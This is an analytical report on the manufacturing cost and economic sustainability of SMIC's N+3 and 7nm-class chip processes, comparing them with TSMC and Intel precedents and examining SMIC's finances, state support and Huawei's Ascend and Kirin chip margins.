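All these comparisons assume that N+3, SMIC's newest process, is a 5nm process, but it isn't. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected N+3 to fit more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. A November 2025 press article, which Chen shared on a chip industry forum (*Kirin 9030*, 2025), gave a density of about 125 million and compared the process to a Samsung 5nm one. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* then found N+3 much less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown put its density at 113.4 million, close to that of TSMC's N6.

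Their figure is a standard measure of logic density that weights a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, at 40%. Ahmad and Wagner consider a process with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre to be on par with TSMC's N5, so N5 fits about 22% more transistors than N+3 into the same area. The difference for a whole AI chip is probably smaller because much of the die is memory, which shrinks less than logic.

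The lower density raises the cost per transistor. If an N+3 wafer cost 20% more than an N5 wafer, each transistor, working or not, would cost 46% more (1.2 × 1.22). But the 20% was an estimate for a denser process with more quadruple-patterned layers, so an N+3 wafer may well be cheaper than TSMC's N5 wafer.

A rough lower estimate based on CSET's 2020 prices puts an N+3 wafer at about $11,200, or 34% less than a TSMC 5nm wafer. This assumes that an N+3 wafer costs 20% more than a TSMC 7nm wafer, priced at $9,346, and it treats price ratios as cost ratios. The comparison makes SMIC's costs look too low relative to TSMC's. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, TSMC's 5nm wafers were unusually expensive in 2020 because the machines were new and had not depreciated. SMIC is now adding new machines too.

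The table shows the cost per working transistor for dies of equal size, at a defect density (D0) of 0.20 for N+3 and 0.07 for TSMC. The comparison with N6 assumes a wafer-cost ratio of 1.2 because nobody has published a ratio.

| N+3 compared with | Wafer-cost ratio | 140 sq mm | 400 sq mm | 665 sq mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| TSMC N5, wafer 20% dearer | 1.20 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
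| TSMC N5, wafer 34% cheaper | 0.66 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

SMIC's cost for the Ascend 950 is therefore 1.3 to 2.5 times the N5 cost if the yield assumption is unchanged. A TSMC customer could also put the same circuit on a smaller N5 die, which would have a better yield and raise SMIC's relative cost by another 2% to 9%.

The comparison with N6 is cleaner because the two processes have almost the same density and only N6 uses EUV. It suggests that an AI die of the 950's size costs SMIC about twice as much per working transistor as it would on N6, mostly because of defects. Ahmad and Wagner also concluded that N+3 does not match N6 on cost, though they published no ratio.

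Cost per transistor is still a poor measure of cost per unit of performance. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of phone chips, one of Apple's low-power cores was 20% faster on integer tests than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and drew 1 W, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 W. Apple's core designs account for part of that gap and its newer TSMC process for the rest. In a data centre, a less efficient chip also costs more in electricity to run.

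### TSMC's 7nm process as a precedent

The best evidence that DUV can be commercially viable at 7nm is the demand for TSMC's first 7nm process, which didn't use EUV. In 2019 TSMC was the only pure-play foundry (one with no chip products of its own) making 7nm chips, and leading designers queued for them. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* found that TSMC was the only pure-play foundry in its comparison to earn more per wafer in 2019 than in 2014, with an increase of 13%. These figures measure revenue rather than profit, but customers clearly thought the chips were worth the price.

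EUV wasn't obviously cheaper than multi-patterning during the 7nm generation. A Siemens article on that generation described multi-patterning as more cost-effective than EUV at that stage, and cited wafer-cost estimates from the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. EUV later became more cost-effective as its machines became more productive. SMIC's cost disadvantage therefore comes partly from advances in EUV elsewhere, and would exist even if SMIC ran its DUV lines as well as TSMC did in 2019.

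N+2 resembles this precedent quite closely. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, put the logic density of SMIC's first 7nm process at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's first generation. Jones expected SMIC to reach a second generation by tightening the dimensions to match TSMC's. Like TSMC in 2019, SMIC sells to customers with few alternatives, in SMIC's case because of export controls. The main difference is TSMC's lower defect density.

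### Intel's 10nm process as a precedent

Intel's experience is less encouraging, and N+3 has more in common with Intel's 10nm process. Intel planned to start volume production at 10nm in 2016. The process combined quadruple patterning with cobalt wiring and a new placement of the gate's electrical contact, directly above the working part of the transistor. SemiAnalysis writes that the yield was bad and took Intel three years to fix. According to Ahmad and Wagner, N+3 also uses quadruple patterning and this contact placement, and it has the same 3:2 ratio of metal lines to gates as Intel's 10nm family.

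Intel later renamed an improved version of the process Intel 7 and made processors on it in large volumes, but it was still expensive. In the forum thread *Intel's Foundry Business discloses a $7B operating loss*, a seller of chip cost models, apparently Scotten Jones, wrote that Intel's 10nm and Intel 7 processes would cost much more than TSMC's 7nm even in the same factory. Intel also runs its factories in more expensive countries. As a result, making a wafer cost Intel about as much as TSMC charged for one. A foundry with such costs would have no margin left if it matched TSMC's price.

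Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed part of the company's manufacturing losses on its decision not to adopt EUV. The manufacturing division lost $7 billion in 2023 on revenue of $18.9 billion (Frazzoli, 2024, *New Intel financial reporting structure highlights Intel Foundry’s loss of $7B*). Gelsinger told investors that the cost of 100 million transistors roughly halves between Intel's last processes without EUV and its first with it. TechCentral reported that EUV machines can cost more than $150 million each but are more cost-effective than the earlier tools.

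The halving Gelsinger described is a poor measure of how much EUV alone saves. The newer processes are also denser, so their transistors would probably have become cheaper even with the same lithography. Gelsinger was also trying to convince investors that the losses would end as Intel moved to EUV.

Others explain Intel's costs differently. SemiAnalysis points to Intel's lower machine use and worse yields compared with TSMC. SemiAccurate's *Why Are Intel’s Production Costs So High?* (2025) says the yields are fine and blames expensive packaging and large processor cores. Its argument concerns Intel's processes in 2025, so it doesn't contradict the account of the first years of 10nm, but it does show that avoiding EUV can't explain the whole $7 billion loss.

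Intel's case shows that a company can sell millions of quadruple-patterned chips for years even when its wafers cost far more than a competitor's. Intel could afford this because it sold finished processors for much more than the silicon cost. Huawei is in a similar position with the Ascend. SMIC sells wafers, so it depends on Huawei and its other customers to pay enough for them.

### N+4 and the cost of going further

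The process that would really test the 2023 estimate is N+4, which Ahmad and Wagner projected from what they saw in N+3. They expect it to reach the 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre that put it on par with N5. SMIC would have to make several changes at once:

1. It would reduce the number of the lowest metal lines in each row of logic cells from five to four, which would help cut the height of the row from 228 to 198 nm.
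2. It would halve the spacing between the two types of transistor, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC on its 3nm family, to make them fit into the shorter row.
3. It would tighten the pitch of the gates from 57 to 54 nm, about what Intel achieved at 10nm without EUV.
4. It would print the M2 metal layer, and probably M1, with quadruple instead of double patterning.

The shorter rows allow 15% more transistors and the tighter gates another 6%, which together give the 22% gain. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder, take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the move from N+2 to N+3.

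N+4 lowers the cost per working transistor only if the additional defects and processing don't cancel out that 22%. If N+3 has a D0 of 0.20 and an N+4 wafer costs 10% more, N+4 breaks even on a 400 mm² die at a D0 of about 0.225. If the wafer costs 20% more, N+4 is more expensive even at a D0 of 0.205. Huawei could tolerate more defects by shrinking the Ascend 950's circuit to a die of about 330 mm² instead of adding transistors, which would raise the break-even D0 in the 10% case to about 0.27.

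Wang's modelled yields suggest that large chips would not meet this threshold. According to LaPedus, Wang expected yields on a 5nm-class process to range from 36% for phone chips to 15% for large AI chips, compared with 46% to 25% at 7nm. A process as dense as N+4 would fit about 48% more transistors on each wafer than N+2. At these yields, and with die sizes unchanged, a wafer of phone chips would have 16% more working transistors than on N+2, while a wafer of large AI chips would have 11% fewer. These figures do not account for any increase in wafer cost.

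Jones reached a similar view in 2022. Quadruple patterning with immersion scanners can print lines at a 20 nm pitch, fine enough even for a 3nm process, but cutting those lines would take many masks, which would restrict chip designers and send costs "spiraling". SMIC might still introduce N+4 for phones, where dies are small and buyers pay for battery life.

Ahmad and Wagner also sketched an N+5 process with 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, which would supply power from the back of the wafer. That would let SMIC relax some of the metal pitches on the front, but would require wafer thinning, alignment from the back and another set of metal layers. They don't expect it to compete on cost with the processes it would match in density.

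## Judging whether production can be sustained economically

A process can cost more than a competitor's and still pay for itself if customers have nowhere else to go. Whether China's 7nm-class production pays for itself depends on which costs its sales have to cover. Four tests, each stricter than the last, separate the possible meanings:

1. Running costs: sales cover materials, wages, energy and repairs.
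2. Depreciation: sales also cover the wear on machines and buildings, whose purchase price accountants spread over several years.
3. Investment: the cash that comes in also pays for new machines, both to replace old ones and to expand.
4. Independence: the producer does all this without state support.

A factory that can't cover its running costs would save money by closing. One that covers them but not depreciation can continue until its machines wear out. One that covers both but can't fund new investment can keep its present lines going but needs outside money to grow.

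### SMIC's results

In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had revenue of $3.19 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 29.9%. Depreciation and amortisation made up $946 million of those costs, or about 42% by 凤凰网's calculation. The table applies the four tests to the whole company. The annual figures come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026).

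| Test | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | Operating profit before depreciation | $3.70bn | $4.92bn | $1.98bn |
| Depreciation | Operating profit | $0.47bn | $1.11bn | $0.71bn |
| Investment | Operating cash as a share of capital spending | 41% | 38% | 108% |
| Independence | Operating profit without government funding | $0.07bn | $0.64bn | About $0.59bn |

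The last figure assumes that government funding continued at its 2025 average of $118 million a quarter.

SMIC covers its running costs easily. It also covers depreciation, but in 2024 government funding made up 85% of its operating profit.

SMIC fails the investment test over any long period. From 2021 to 2025 its operations generated $18.1 billion in cash, and it spent $34.0 billion on plant and equipment. But most of the 2025 spending went on expansion, and fast-growing companies often spend more than they earn. A fairer test is whether SMIC can pay to replace its existing plant and equipment as it wears out, and depreciation is a rough guide to that cost. In 2025 SMIC's operating cash flow was $3.19 billion and its depreciation was $3.81 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from a deliberate build-up of inventory, so SMIC could have covered roughly the cost of maintaining its existing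 factories from its own cash.

The third quarter of 2026 was probably worse for SMIC than it looks. SMIC also put $1.31 billion into associates, companies in which it holds a minority stake, after $958 million in the second quarter and $126 million in all of 2025. 凤凰网 notes that SMIC did not name the recipients. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds, but if others are building chip factories, its capital spending is higher than it appears.

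State support for SMIC extends beyond government grants, its most visible form. Tax holidays and concessions saved the company $220 million in 2025. Its yuan loans, worth $12.1 billion, carried an average interest rate of 1.74%, and more than half of its borrowing was not due for over five years. Outside investors in its subsidiaries, many of them state funds, held $13.6 billion of its equity. Their share of the 2025 profit amounted to a return of about 2.4%, and the subsidiaries paid them no dividends.

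If SMIC had received no grants in 2025 and had paid two percentage points more interest on its yuan loans, its profit before tax would have fallen from $1,073 million to about $360 million, less than the $398 million it earned in interest on its deposits. After tax at the standard 25% rate, its return on total equity would have been 0.8%. SMIC would have survived such a year, but private investors would have been very unlikely to fund its expansion.

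SMIC's financial outlook improved in 2026. 付 and 王 forecast that profit attributable to its own shareholders will be $1.51 billion for the year, about 7% of their equity at the end of 2025.

### Why the company's totals say little about 7nm

SMIC reports its business as a single segment, so it doesn't publish profit by process. Its management credited much of the third quarter's growth to power, memory and controller chips, which SMIC makes on older processes. 凤凰网 calculates that wafer revenue from industrial and automotive chips more than doubled in a year to about $590 million, while revenue from smartphone chips fell by about 10% to $440 million. 付 and 王 add that SMIC moved capacity from phones and some consumer products to power and specialty memory chips. SMIC could therefore have had its record quarter even if its 7nm lines lost money.

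SMIC doesn't publish a price for its 7nm wafers, so the calculations below assume $14,000 per wafer. This is CSET's 2020 estimate for a TSMC 7nm wafer plus a 50% premium, the top of the range the Financial Times reported. At that price, 23,000 wafers a month would bring in $966 million a quarter. Less than 5% of SMIC's capacity would then account for 30% of its revenue, so the 7nm lines could greatly raise or lower its profit.

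Two figures in SMIC's accounts are hard to reconcile with the revenue from 20,000 7nm-class wafers a month at $14,000 each. SMIC's largest customer in 2025 accounted for 8.0% of revenue, or $746 million, which would buy only 4,400 wafers a month at that price. Huawei should have bought far more than that if SMIC was making 20,000. Smartphone revenue is also too low. The $440 million in the third quarter would pay for about 10,500 wafers a month even if every phone chip SMIC made were 7nm-class, but 40 million new Kirin chips a year would require 11,500.

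Huawei may order through several companies that SMIC counts as separate customers, or it may pay much less than $14,000. It might also own some of the machines and pay SMIC only to run them. The simplest explanation is that SMIC sold fewer 7nm-class wafers than most estimates assume. The accounts don't show which explanation is right, but it is difficult to defend both a high wafer count and a high wafer price.

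### The subsidiary with the advanced lines

SMIC's subsidiary SMIC South runs its 7nm process, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). SMIC owned 40.06% of SMIC South at the end of 2025. Most of the other shareholders that Zhitong Finance (2025) listed are national and Shanghai chip funds.

SMIC publishes SMIC South's results only combined with those of four other part-owned subsidiaries. In 2025 the five had revenue of $6.41 billion and a profit of $377 million. Outside investors' share of that profit was $303 million, or 80%, although they owned no more than about 60% of any of the five. This is possible only if some of the subsidiaries made losses and SMIC bore a large part of those losses.

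SMIC North, one of the five subsidiaries, makes chips at 28nm to 65nm, and its separate figures help show where the profits were earned. It earned 1.54 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026). At that pace, it would earn about $330 million over a full year, and outsiders' 49% share would be about $162 million. This implies that the other four subsidiaries earned only about $46 million in total, but that the outsiders' share of their results was about $141 million.

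SMIC South is the only one of those four in which outsiders own more than half. If S is its profit, O is the combined result of the other three and m is the outsiders' average share of that result, then in millions of dollars:

**S + O = 46**

**0.60 × S + m × O = 141**

Outsiders owned between 30% and 46% of each of the three. If m was 30%, SMIC South earned about $420 million and the others lost about $380 million. If m was 46%, SMIC South earned about $860 million and the others lost about $810 million. The results could fall outside these ranges if one of the three made a large profit while another made a large loss. However, TrendForce describes heavy depreciation at SMIC's new Beijing and Oriental factories, which fits losses at all or most of the three.

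SMIC South therefore probably covered its depreciation in 2025. This is better evidence than the company-wide margin, and it contradicts the common assumption that profits from older chips must be subsidizing 7nm. But SMIC South also makes 14nm chips, and its profit includes any grants and tax breaks it received. SMIC has a separate subsidiary for research and development, so SMIC South may not bear the full cost of developing its processes. If it had to cover SMIC's entire research budget of $774 million, it would make no profit over most of the range.

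The five SMIC subsidiaries don't take in enough from operations to pay for their own expansion. Together they took in $1.82 billion from operations in 2025 and spent $4.55 billion on investment. In December, SMIC and the state funds agreed to put another $7.78 billion into SMIC South. TrendForce lists the new investors as the third national chip fund and six state banks, while Trivium China lists SMIC, the national fund and Shanghai funds. The banks may be taking part through the national fund, in which state banks hold stakes.

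The investors agreed to pay about $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital, which values the subsidiary at about $21.9 billion. A profit of $420–860 million would be a 2–4% return on that valuation. The investors either expect much higher profits later or are investing for other reasons.

SMIC is also buying out the other owners of SMIC North. Caixin Global (2025) reported that SMIC would issue new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the sellers, which include the national fund and Beijing government investment vehicles. Once the deal is complete, SMIC North's results should drop out of the combined figures, leaving outsiders with one fewer unknown when they estimate SMIC South's profit.

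### What a wafer is worth as AI chips

Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the Ascend 950DT and assumed $20,000, well below the roughly $37,000 that Reuters has since reported. The table shows the cost of the two logic dies in each working chip, including the dies that Huawei loses to defects, speed limits and packaging.

| Case | Usable dies per wafer | Logic silicon per working chip | Share of $20,000 | Share of $37,000 |
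|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central yields | 54 | $640 | 3% | 2% |
| Defect density of 0.30 | 37 | $960 | 5% | 3% |
| All three yields at their low values | 26 | $1,550 | 8% | 4% |
| Central yields, wafer price of $28,000 | 54 | $1,290 | 6% | 3% |

Poor yields hardly matter at these prices. With the central values for later losses, defects would have to ruin about 97% of the dies before logic silicon accounted for half of the $20,000 price. Paying SMIC twice as much for each wafer would cost Huawei only 3% of the price of a chip. If SMIC's 7nm lines do lose money, Huawei could easily cover the losses.

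Memory costs much more than logic. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM. At that price, the 144 GB in a 950DT costs $2,160, or $2,700 after packaging losses. A Shenzhen broker quoted $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a chip would cost $16,000. Huawei's margin on the 950DT therefore depends far more on what it pays for memory than on SMIC's yield. These figures leave out the cost of packaging, circuit boards, software and chip design.

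Tsai and Li reported in early 2025 that the Ascend 910C had become profitable as its yield reached 40%. No published accounts confirm this. At $14,000 a wafer and CSIS's packaging yield of 75%, raising the die yield from 20% to 40% would have cut the cost of the logic silicon in each 910C from about $2,330 to $1,170. At the price of 50,000 yuan (about $7,100) used in Zafar's article on Morgan Stanley's forecast, the silicon's share of the price would have fallen from 33% to 16%. That saving could make an unprofitable product profitable. But the silicon was affordable even at a 20% yield, so the claim depends mostly on how Huawei counts its other costs. TSMC had also made many of the dies, and profits on those chips would not be evidence of SMIC's production costs.

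### What a wafer is worth as phone chips

Phone chips leave much less room for error. Ahmad and Wagner compare the Kirin 9030's performance with that of three-year-old Android flagships, so the assumed price of an equivalent chip is $100. The $14,000 wafer figure is also an assumption. The parametric yield is 85%, and packaging costs extra.

| Share of dies without defects | Usable chips per wafer | Silicon per chip | Left from $100 |
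|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (central estimate for N+3) | 289 | $48 | $52 |
| 66% (defect density of 0.30) | 251 | $56 | $44 |
| 50% (low end of CSIS's range for N+2) | 190 | $74 | $26 |
| 30% (a third of TSMC's) | 114 | $123 | −$23 |

The margin disappears when fewer than about 37% of dies are free of defects. At the yields CSIS reported, Huawei still has some margin, but moving to a harder process could easily eliminate it.

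The price of a comparable chip from an outside supplier understates what the Kirin is worth to Huawei. Before SMIC could make Huawei's chips, Huawei used Qualcomm processors, and export controls limited it to versions without 5G. Without the Kirin, Huawei would therefore be selling a flagship phone that few people would buy, so it can weigh the chip's high cost against its profit on the whole phone.

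At the central yields, a wafer supplies enough logic for about 22 Ascend 950DTs, worth $435,000 at Epoch AI's price, or for 289 Kirins, worth $28,900. Huawei can therefore sell the AI chips from a wafer for 15 times as much as the phone chips, provided it can get the memory, so Patel and colleagues' argument that phone chips make better business sense doesn't hold for Huawei. SMIC earns the same from either product if it charges by the wafer, and would prefer phone chips only if it has to pay for bad dies.

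### Is it a political project?

When SMIC was preparing its 5nm-class process in early 2024, commentators told Asia Times that it was more likely a political project than a commercially feasible one. The strongest evidence for this view is the amount of state money involved. China's third national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, slightly more than its two predecessors combined, according to Fortune (2024). The finance ministry holds the largest stake. The fund's total equals more than five years of SMIC's capital spending at the 2025 rate, but it has to support the whole industry. Patel and colleagues report that the fund put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT. Local governments also contribute. TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026) describes one city fund that grew by 5.5 billion yuan in a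 single step.

SMIC's accounts also leave out what Huawei spends. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of equipment in 2024, close to SMIC's total capital spending of $7.66 billion that year. Patel and colleagues add that SiCarrier, Huawei's toolmaking company, had raised $2.8 billion. A full account of Chinese 7nm production would include at least part of these sums, so it would look worse than SMIC's.

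Huawei can probably afford it, though. The 2024 equipment purchases come to $700–970 a chip if spread over 1.5 million Ascends a year for five to seven years, the usual depreciation period for chipmaking equipment. That is manageable for a 950DT priced at $20,000, but it is a larger share of the price of cheaper models. The estimate also excludes the equipment Huawei has bought since 2024.

Another objection is that SMIC would earn more by using the same resources for other chips. Its average revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1,008 for each 200 mm equivalent, or $2,270 for a 300 mm wafer. A 7nm-class wafer at $14,000 earns about six times that average but needs about 60 lithography passes. If a 28nm wafer earns the average and needs ten passes on the same scanners (the number of passes is a guess), SMIC earns roughly the same per pass from both. On these numbers, 7nm doesn't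 clearly waste scanner time, but it isn't especially attractive either, because it also needs more etching, inspection and engineering work. Demand for SMIC's power and memory chips is growing faster than its capacity, so the money and floor space spent on 7nm have other profitable uses.

High prices are the main commercial means of sustaining production. Ma reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects a severe shortage of foundry capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC is already raising prices in stages. 付 and 王 report that management expects higher prices and a better product mix to add 2 to 3 percentage points to revenue in the fourth quarter. They see no basis for raising prices on phone chips or cheaper consumer chips, where demand is weak. The shortage therefore helps Huawei's Ascend AI chips more than its Kirin phone chips.

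These prices may exist only because customers are captive. China accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter, up from 86.2% a year earlier, and according to the headline of James's article, US sanctions gave the company a captive AI market. A captive market can sustain production for as long as it lasts, but it is not evidence that SMIC could compete without the controls.

Experience should also lower costs. If the defect density on N+3 fell from 0.20 to 0.15, the cost of each defect-free Ascend 950 die would fall by 18% with no change in the wafer price. Moving to N+4 would push costs back up, but SMIC can delay that increase by staying on N+3 for longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+3 for the Ascend 960 and to move to N+4 only with the 970, in late 2028.

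The government appears to value supply above SMIC's profit. The clearest sign is the forced licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's Huali, which Ahmad and Wagner reported. During a shortage, a company with the country's only 7nm-class lines would normally keep its processes to itself. Licensing them gives SMIC's customers a second supplier and will eventually weaken SMIC's control over prices. The state benefits because licensing spreads development costs over more wafers and makes supply less dependent on one company. If the government is prepared to sacrifice SMIC's profit in this way, a poor result on the independence test is a weak reason to forecast lower output.

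### What could break the economics

Renewed access to Nvidia's best chips would lower the Ascend's price the most. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, with 6.75 times the peak performance of the 950DT in FP4, a low-precision number format. If Chinese customers could buy the B300 freely and cared only about that measure, the 950DT would have to sell for about $5,900. Logic and memory would cost about $3,300 at the central yields and the low memory price, leaving $2,600 for everything else. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the two chips offer the same value at Epoch AI's prices, so Huawei would keep some customers at $20,000. Nvidia's better software would lower the 950DT's price further.

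In November 2026, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said agreement was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Ma. The Chinese government could also protect Huawei by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips.

A ban on servicing foreign machines would reduce output more than it would hurt margins. If scanner availability fell from 80% to 60%, as considered earlier, wafer output would fall by 25% but depreciation would stay the same. With depreciation at half of production costs, each wafer would cost about 17% more, which Ascend buyers would barely notice.

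SMIC warns investors that only a few suppliers worldwide can provide some of its materials, parts, software and services. It seems to have prepared for interruptions by building up stock. At the end of 2025 it held $1.79 billion of raw materials, nearly four times its direct material costs for the year. That stock probably includes spare parts, which could keep machines running for some time but would not replace the engineers who maintain them.

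Weaker demand is a greater danger to SMIC than to Huawei because so many of SMIC's costs are fixed. Between 2022 and 2023, its revenue fell by 13% and its operating profit by 81%. It now has far more equipment to depreciate, so another fall of that size could leave it unable to cover depreciation. It would still cover its running costs, so the factories would keep producing, but the state would have to decide whether to pay for new ones. Zhao expects AI computing chips to remain scarce even after mid-2028, so a slump is more likely to come from phones and consumer products.

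Reduced state support would mainly stop capacity growth. SMIC could cut its spending on expansion and keep running its existing lines on the cash they bring in. An estimator who doubts the support will last should therefore lower forecasts of new capacity for 2027 and later but leave the existing lines in the count.
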